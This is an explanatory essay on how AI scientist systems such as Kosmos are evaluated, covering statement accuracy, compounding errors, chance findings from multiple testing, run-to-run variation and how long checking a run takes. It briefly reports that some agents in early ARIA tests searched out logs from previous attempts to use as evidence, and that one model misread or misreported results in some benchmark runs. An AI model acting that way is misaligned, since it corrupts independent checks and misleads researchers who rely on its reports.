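Adding graders can still help if they work independently. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual ratings. But it's hard to find several independent specialists in a narrow field. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, second annotators from even slightly different specialities often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the marks more accurate.

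## What statement accuracy leaves out in long autonomous runs

A Kosmos run produces three or four discovery narratives. Mitchener and colleagues count about 25 statements in each, which makes 75–100 per run. Graders refuted 20.6% of the statements in the graded sample. At that rate, they would refute about 15–21 statements per run, or roughly five in each narrative.

An error-free narrative would be rare. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 statements passed would be 0.794²⁵, or about 0.3%. Errors probably cluster in some narratives, leaving others much cleaner. A reader can't pick out the bad statements by looking for missing sources, because every statement links to a notebook or a paper.

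The total also grows with use. A laboratory that started one run every working day would collect 300–400 refutable statements a month.

### When a finding needs several analyses to be right

An error matters more when later steps depend on it. Each narrative draws on eight or nine trajectories. Suppose a finding holds only if eight analyses are all right, and each has an 85.5% chance of being right, the rate at which graders reproduced data analysis statements. If the errors are independent, all eight have a 0.855⁸, or 29%, chance of being right. For nine analyses, the chance is 24%.

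This is only a rough guide, because the graders marked individual statements rather than whole runs. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. For example, a file that pairs mice with the wrong measurements can make every analysis that uses it wrong.

Suppose a shared fault like this has a 10% chance of ruining all eight analyses, and each analysis otherwise has a 95% chance of being right. A single analysis is then right 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, as before. But the chance that all eight are right is 0.9 × 0.95⁸, or about 60%. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values.

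| Chance of a fault that ruins all eight analyses | Chance that each analysis is right if there is no such fault | Chance that all eight are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 29% |
| 5% | 90% | 41% |
| 10% | 95% | 60% |
| 14.5% | 100% | 85.5% |

Graders would measure the same accuracy rate, 85.5%, in all four cases. Shared errors make a flawless finding more likely, but they make agreement between analyses weaker evidence, to the point that eight agreeing analyses in the last row are no better evidence than one.

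A finding can hold even when one of the analyses in a run is wrong. In one case study, Kosmos compared maps of the connections between nerve cells in several species. It ran a strict statistical test that wrongly rejected the idea that the measurements follow similar distributions, although the curves visibly lay on top of each other. Other analyses fitted the curves directly and reached the same main result as the human researchers.

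In another case study, which looked for proteins that cause heart scarring, one analysis failed partly because the data file stored many very small p-values as zero. Kosmos switched to a different method instead of repairing the first one. It identified the protein SOD2 as protective, as did a human analysis of the same data.

Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a binding site for miR-222, a small RNA molecule. Mitchener and colleagues found that this site doesn't match any binding site predicted in current databases. The statistical link between SOD2 and scarring could therefore be right even if the proposed mechanism is wrong. A report could contain many accurate statements about the link and still mislead a reader who wanted to act on the mechanism.

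A mistake that makes the system abandon a good idea may not show up in the accuracy rate. If Kosmos had dropped the idea of similar distributions after the strict test, the report might have contained no statement about it to grade.

### A reproducible result can still be luck

Kosmos carries out an average of 166 data analysis trajectories per run, and each can include several statistical tests. Only a few of the results reach the reports. A grader checks whether a result can be reproduced from the same data, but a result that reflects only a chance pattern in that data will also be reproducible.

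Suppose a run on the 60 lakes tests 160 possible relationships between pollutants and animals, and 16 of them are real. The tests detect 80% of the real ones, or about 13. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, they also flag 5% of the other 144, or about 7. The run therefore produces about 20 significant results, 36% of which are flukes. If the report presents all 20, a grader who repeats the tests on the same table will reproduce every one, and the accuracy rate will be 100%.

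The share of flukes depends on how many of the relationships are real. If only four of the 160 were real, about 71% of the significant results would be flukes.

Analysts can guard against this by lowering the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests, so a run with 160 tests would need p < 0.0003. Kosmos used this correction in the heart study, with a threshold of p < 0.0000352, which implies about 1,420 tests. The p-value for SOD2 was about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which is too small for luck to be a plausible explanation.

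Other results in the case studies could more easily be due to chance. In the Alzheimer's study, Kosmos reported that a group of proteins began to decline faster at a certain point in the disease, with p = 0.017. A run that tested 160 non-existent relationships would produce about three p-values that low. The test did follow from a specific hypothesis, and Mitchener and colleagues found that the activity of the corresponding genes also declines in another dataset, which supports the decline but not the point at which it speeds up.

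The diabetes study has a clearer example. Kosmos examined a genetic variant that protects against type 2 diabetes and tested whether any of 12 proteins that control gene activity target five nearby genes. Only ATF3 was a significant match (p = 0.042), based on two of the five genes. If these were 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone was 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether the p-value allows for the number of tests. Kosmos included ATF3 in its explanation of how the variant protects people.

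The same study also shows that a result can be reproducible and partly circular. Kosmos ranked variants with a score that it had devised:

score = probability that the variant is causal × (1 + agreement between datasets + experimental evidence)

The experimental evidence part of the score included a point for support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that maps where proteins attach to DNA. Kosmos then tested the score by counting how often ChIP-seq supported its predictions, and the rate was 3.3 times as high in the top fifth of the ranking as in the bottom fifth. Some of that difference arose because ChIP-seq support itself raises the score. A grader who repeated the calculation would still get 3.3 and mark the statement Supported.

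### Accurate answers to unhelpful questions

A system can also spend hours on something nobody needs to know. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes", and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not measure whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to be interesting. If a biologist asks why snails are disappearing from the lakes and the report describes how shell colour varies with depth, the run has failed even if every statement is accurate.

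Rodriques and Hinks write that the longer Kosmos runs, the more likely it is to chase spurious correlations, and they expect that the value of a run might eventually start to fall. Yet academic groups that rated the output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles counted more valuable findings in the longer runs. Both can be true, because the number of valuable findings can rise while their share of the output falls.

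The groups' estimates of how much work the findings represented suggest that later cycles add less. Mitchener and colleagues say that these estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, to 6.14 months. The first five cycles therefore added about three months of work, or 0.6 months per cycle, and the next 15 added another three, or 0.2 months per cycle. The paper describes the number of valuable findings as growing linearly, and the launch announcement says the same of the time estimates. A straight line could fit the time estimates, but only if it started above zero.

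The ratings stop at cycle 20, so they don't show whether value falls after that. The Alzheimer's run continued to cycle 35, and the team preferred the narrative from cycle 8. Mitchener and colleagues do not break the accuracy rate down by cycle, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop a run either.

### Different runs, different findings

Two runs with the same objective and data may lead to different discoveries. Mitchener and colleagues list this as a limitation of Kosmos. For example, one run on the lakes might blame zinc for the loss of snails and another might blame warm water. Both reports could be 80% accurate, but someone who read only one wouldn't know about the other explanation.

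A finding that appears in only one run may still be true. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a given real effect, three independent runs will all miss it 22% of the time. Runs that share the same data and language models can also repeat the same mistake, so a finding that appears in every run may be false.

The way a scientist prepares the data also changes the result. In preliminary runs for three of the seven case studies (cooled mice, heart scarring and diabetes), the focus and results varied with the preparation. Mitchener and colleagues do not show those results, so readers can't tell how much they varied.

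The wording of the objective matters too. In the diabetes run, the objective printed in the supplement was to rank genetic variants by agreement between datasets, experimental evidence and the probability of causality, among other things. According to the paper, Kosmos devised its score for the variants "without explicit instruction", but the components of the score were already in the objective. Kosmos did choose the formula, but a scientist who had asked only for protective variants might have received a different ranking.

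Rowstron and Chadha (2026) studied variation between runs more directly in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, and built a simple AI scientist called Albert. In one test, Albert had to design a simulated alloy from 40 ingredients using as few experiments as possible. They ran this test 50 times for each combination of language model and set-up.

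Letting Albert write code did not reliably improve its scores. Some runs produced a useful program, while others got stuck in long debugging or optimisation loops. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments per run and GPT-5.4 averaged about 35. Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average, but it took much longer and had many failed runs.

Each experiment also returned a noisy measurement, but the final score depended on the alloy's true quality, so an alloy could look excellent because of one lucky reading. This is the selection problem again, and a sensible agent would repeat the measurement before choosing that alloy.

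Repeated runs are a useful check only if they are separate. In early tests, some agents looked for logs from previous attempts and used them as evidence, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs. If a second Kosmos run could read the first run's report, agreement between the two would be a much weaker check.

### How much work a run represents

The launch announcement gives the accuracy rate in the same sentence as a claim that Kosmos can do six months of a scientist's work in a day. The two figures measure different things, and the six-month figure comes from estimates, not from timing scientists on the same task.

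Mitchener and colleagues made one estimate of the work in an average run by counting its tasks. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per notebook, the total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

Rodriques and Hinks say the two-hour figure is in line with estimates by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, but those estimates are for software tasks. The result is also sensitive to both assumptions.

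| Assumption | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes per paper and 2 hours per notebook | 4.1 months |
| 5 minutes per paper and 2 hours per notebook | 2.6 months |
| 15 minutes per paper and 4 hours per notebook | 6.0 months |
| The original times, but only for the 12–18% of trajectories that the reports draw on | 0.5–0.7 months |

The last row is too harsh, because ruling out explanations is part of research. But the original estimate is too generous, because it counts every dead end as work a scientist would have done, even though an experienced scientist might have skipped many of those papers and analyses. A run that followed more dead ends would get a higher estimate.

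The other estimate, 6.14 months, comes from a survey of seven scientists who had supplied research objectives. The Edison team ran Kosmos for them and showed them the reports. The scientists were first asked how long it had taken them to produce a similar claim in the past, and then how long their laboratory would need to generate "findings like those in the report" without AI tools.

With seven answers and a standard deviation of 2.49 months, a 95% interval for the average runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for bias. The scientists had already seen the findings, and people often misjudge how long work would have taken. The question about their past work may also have influenced their answers.

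It's also unclear whether a "month" here means a calendar month or a month of full-time work. The survey asked how much calendar time the project would take and, separately, how many full-time employees would work on it. Six calendar months is 1.5 months of full-time work for one person at quarter time, but 12 for two full-time people. Mitchener and colleagues don't say whether they combined the two answers.

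Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and also look at three of the seven discoveries that scientists had already made. The original work took about four months each time. This is better evidence because it is based on work people actually did, though Rodriques and Hinks note that nobody knows how much of those four months the scientists spent on these findings.

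None of these estimates depends on whether the output is right. An incorrect notebook counts as two hours of work, just like a correct one. Multiplying 6.14 months by 79.4% also wouldn't show that Kosmos does 4.9 months of accurate work, because one false result at the start could invalidate months of later analysis, while a false background detail might have no effect on it.

### How long it takes to check a run

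Time spent checking a run reduces any time it saves. Mitchener and colleagues say that finding the valuable discoveries in Kosmos's output takes expert scientists in the field a lot of time, but they do not report how long the graders needed.

In DeepFact, the experts who worked with Huang and colleagues spent over 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including the rounds of reconsidering their marks. At that rate, grading the 75–100 statements from a Kosmos run would take roughly 32–42 hours, about one working week.

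That estimate is probably too low, because the DeepFact experts didn't have to analyse data. In the graded sample, 54% of the Kosmos statements were about data analysis. Suppose each of those takes two hours to check, as Mitchener and colleagues assume for a notebook, and each of the others takes 25 minutes. Checking the whole run would then take about 96–127 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work, and using two graders per statement would double that. The total would be lower if one notebook could test several statements, which is likely.

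Three weeks of checking is still much less than four months, so a correct and useful discovery could easily be worth the effort. But checking every statement from five Kosmos runs on the same objective would take about 480–635 hours, or roughly three to four months, which is most of the time that the task-counting estimate attributes to a single run. It would also cost far more than the runs, which were $200 each at launch.

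Software can take over some of this work. On DeepFact's test set, DeepFact-Eval using GPT-4.1 was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checking program. Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence for a statement is often spread across a document rather than contained in one passage. Traditional programs tend to reject a statement when they can't find a single passage that confirms it, while the earlier agents tend to accept a source as support when it is only on the same topic.

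An accuracy of 83.4% means about 17 wrong verdicts per 100 statements, close to the number of statements that graders would refute in a whole Kosmos run. Newer models may do better, but a literature checker can't confirm a data analysis statement unless it can repeat the analysis. Mitchener and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no automated method could reliably judge whether a claim was accurate, new and significant.

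### Whether the Kosmos discoveries hold up

Another way to evaluate a run is to test its main finding. Mitchener and colleagues did this for all seven of their case studies. They present four of the findings as new contributions, and the other three reproduced results that people had already found.

| Main finding | How the team checked it | Result | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling changes nucleotide metabolism in mouse brains | Compared it with the original researchers' analysis of the same data | Nine of the top 15 molecules matched, with almost identical changes | Which pathway was active |
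| Humid air during heating ruins a type of solar cell | Compared it with the original researchers' analysis of the same data | The same main factor and a similar point of failure | Whether the threshold applies to other equipment |
| Measurements of nerve cells follow log-normal distributions | Compared it with the original researchers' analysis of the same data | The same type of distribution | Some of the fitted values |
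| SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | Repeated the main analysis on the same data | 31 of 32 proteins matched | The biological mechanism |
| A genetic variant protects against diabetes through the gene SSR1 | Looked for support in other public datasets | Two datasets linked SSR1 to the variant or the disease | The role of ATF3 |
| Proteins around neurons decline faster from a certain point in Alzheimer's disease | Repeated the analysis and examined gene activity in another dataset | All five repeats agreed, and gene activity also declined | The timing of the faster decline |
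| Ageing neurons lose flippases, which may lead immune cells to remove them | Repeated the analysis and examined other mouse and human data | All ten mouse analyses and four of five human analyses agreed | Whether the loss causes immune cells to remove the neurons |

The first four checks used the same data that Kosmos had analysed, so they show that Kosmos analysed it much as experts would, but they can't reveal a fault in the data. Agreement was especially likely in the heart study, because the objective named the statistical methods and software packages. The effect sizes for the 31 matching proteins had a correlation of 0.9991, which shows that Kosmos could carry out the specified method, but not that it would have chosen that method itself.

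Kosmos matched the researchers' results less closely in the study of nerve cells. Its estimates for eight datasets correlated with the researchers' values at 0.77 for the number of synapses and 0.46 for the number of connected cells. For each measure, the researchers left out two datasets in which the software had produced impossible values. The original preprint was also online before the run, but Mitchener and colleagues found no sign that Kosmos had read or memorised it, and a repeat with models trained before its publication gave the same main findings.

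Some of the evidence goes beyond the original data. In the study of ageing neurons, the team found a similar loss of flippases in people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease, in a brain region that the disease affects early but not in one that it affects later. The proposed explanation predicts this pattern, but it doesn't show that the loss makes immune cells remove the neurons. In the solar cell study, Kosmos also found that the current fell as the level of solvent vapour rose. The researchers had not reported this relationship but later confirmed it.

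These results don't give a success rate for Kosmos, because Mitchener and colleagues chose seven discoveries to highlight and don't say how many other runs produced nothing useful. In three cases, they knew in advance that the dataset contained a finding worth making. People who worked on the paper did most of the checks. When Nusrat and Nusrat independently tested Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation, only one of four claims clearly did better than random genes.

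### Evaluations of findings by other systems

Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but Zitnik and colleagues describe the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and revising it as "still often anecdotal". Case studies are anecdotal even when experts review them carefully.

In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts evaluate OpenScientist in five biomedical case studies. In one, the system built a model from blood plasma proteins, and the model predicted survival in a group of people whose data the researchers had withheld. This is a stronger test than repeating an analysis, because a chance pattern in the original data would probably not predict survival in other people.

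The system also measured how well blood tests for Alzheimer's disease perform and proposed a mechanism linking tau, a protein involved in the disease, to changes in the acidity of a cell's recycling compartments. These case studies are not a random sample of its work, so they don't show how often it succeeds. Roberts and several co-authors of an earlier preprint about the system also worked on the Kosmos paper.

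That preprint, *OpenScientist*, describes a useful safeguard against lucky findings. Its study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, included a randomised negative control, which scrambles the data to remove real relationships. Any "discovery" the system makes in the scrambled data must be due to chance. OpenScientist distinguished the real signal from the randomised controls, and data from an external group of patients supported its hypotheses. The Kosmos evaluation did not include a similar control.

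#### Virtual worlds with hidden rules

Rowstron and Chadha made up the science so that they would know the correct answers. They placed Albert in five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules that don't match the real world, so Albert couldn't rely on remembered facts. It could experiment for up to 24 hours before it had to submit a theory.

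GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Doing well in one field didn't guarantee doing well in another, which is a reason not to apply Kosmos's accuracy rate to fields its three graded reports didn't cover.

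The ARIA score measures how much of the truth a system finds, while statement accuracy measures how much of what it writes is true. The table compares the two for invented theories about a world with five rules.

| Rules in the submitted theory | ARIA score | Statement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 0 wrong | 60% | 100% |
| 3 right, 3 wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 1 right, 0 wrong | 20% | 100% |

A system can get a perfect accuracy rate by stating only what it is sure of. It can also get a high ARIA score by guessing freely, because ARIA doesn't penalize wrong rules. An evaluator would need both measures to tell a careful system from a reckless one, but nobody has a complete list of what a real-world dataset could reveal.

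The ARIA scores also use the best of three runs in each world. A model that found one, two and four rules in its three runs would get credit for four, although a scientist who ran it once could expect about 2.3.

#### Plausible but wrong reports

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks based on problems from real laboratories. In each task, an AI agent receives the data and notes that a laboratory had at a certain point, and requests further experiments within a budget. A second AI agent returns the laboratory's recorded results or, if the laboratory never did the experiment, calculates a result from the laboratory's data or other evidence. The first agent then writes a report, and an AI judge compares it with what the laboratory later found.

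The scoring reflects how important each conclusion is. Each task has a few core points, and a report that doesn't get full credit on all of them scores zero, even if everything else is right. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2.

Wan and Zhu also had a language model sort 126 reports by comparing them with the hidden answers. The model did not see the scores. The researchers checked 29 borderline cases by hand and changed the model's classification in one.

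| Category | Reports |
|---|---|
| Correct | 43 |
| Plausible but wrong | 69 |
| Incomplete | 6 |
| No report | 8 |

A report counted as plausible but wrong if, for example, any main conclusion, cause or recommendation contradicted the hidden answer. It also counted if it left open a main question that the laboratory had been able to settle.

The 69 plausible but wrong reports make up 55% of the sample, but that isn't an estimate of their share among all AI-written reports, because Wan and Zhu deliberately included many failures. They took one passing and two failing runs from each task that had both, and one failing run from each of the other tasks. If every task supplied its full share, the 126 runs would include 37 passing and 89 failing runs, making 71% of the sample failures by design.

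These numbers also imply that at least six of the 43 correct reports came from failing runs. A run with a correct report could still fail because the agent also had to verify its conclusions properly. Graders who mark only whether statements are true would miss that kind of failure.

One failed run shows how accurate observations can lead to a wrong conclusion. A test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, found nothing wrong and ruled them out as the cause. It never tested the step that transferred one microlitre of the sample, which delivered only about 70% of the liquid. The readings were low and the pipettes had passed the water check, so a grader could have marked a statement of either fact Supported.

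Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments. The most common failure, in seven of those runs, was accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In four others, it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in another four, it misread or misreported results. In the remaining run, it used up a scarce material before testing.

Running more experiments seldom helped. Of 21 failed runs by Opus 5.5, only eight had used at least 90% of their budget. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for those runs, only two passed.
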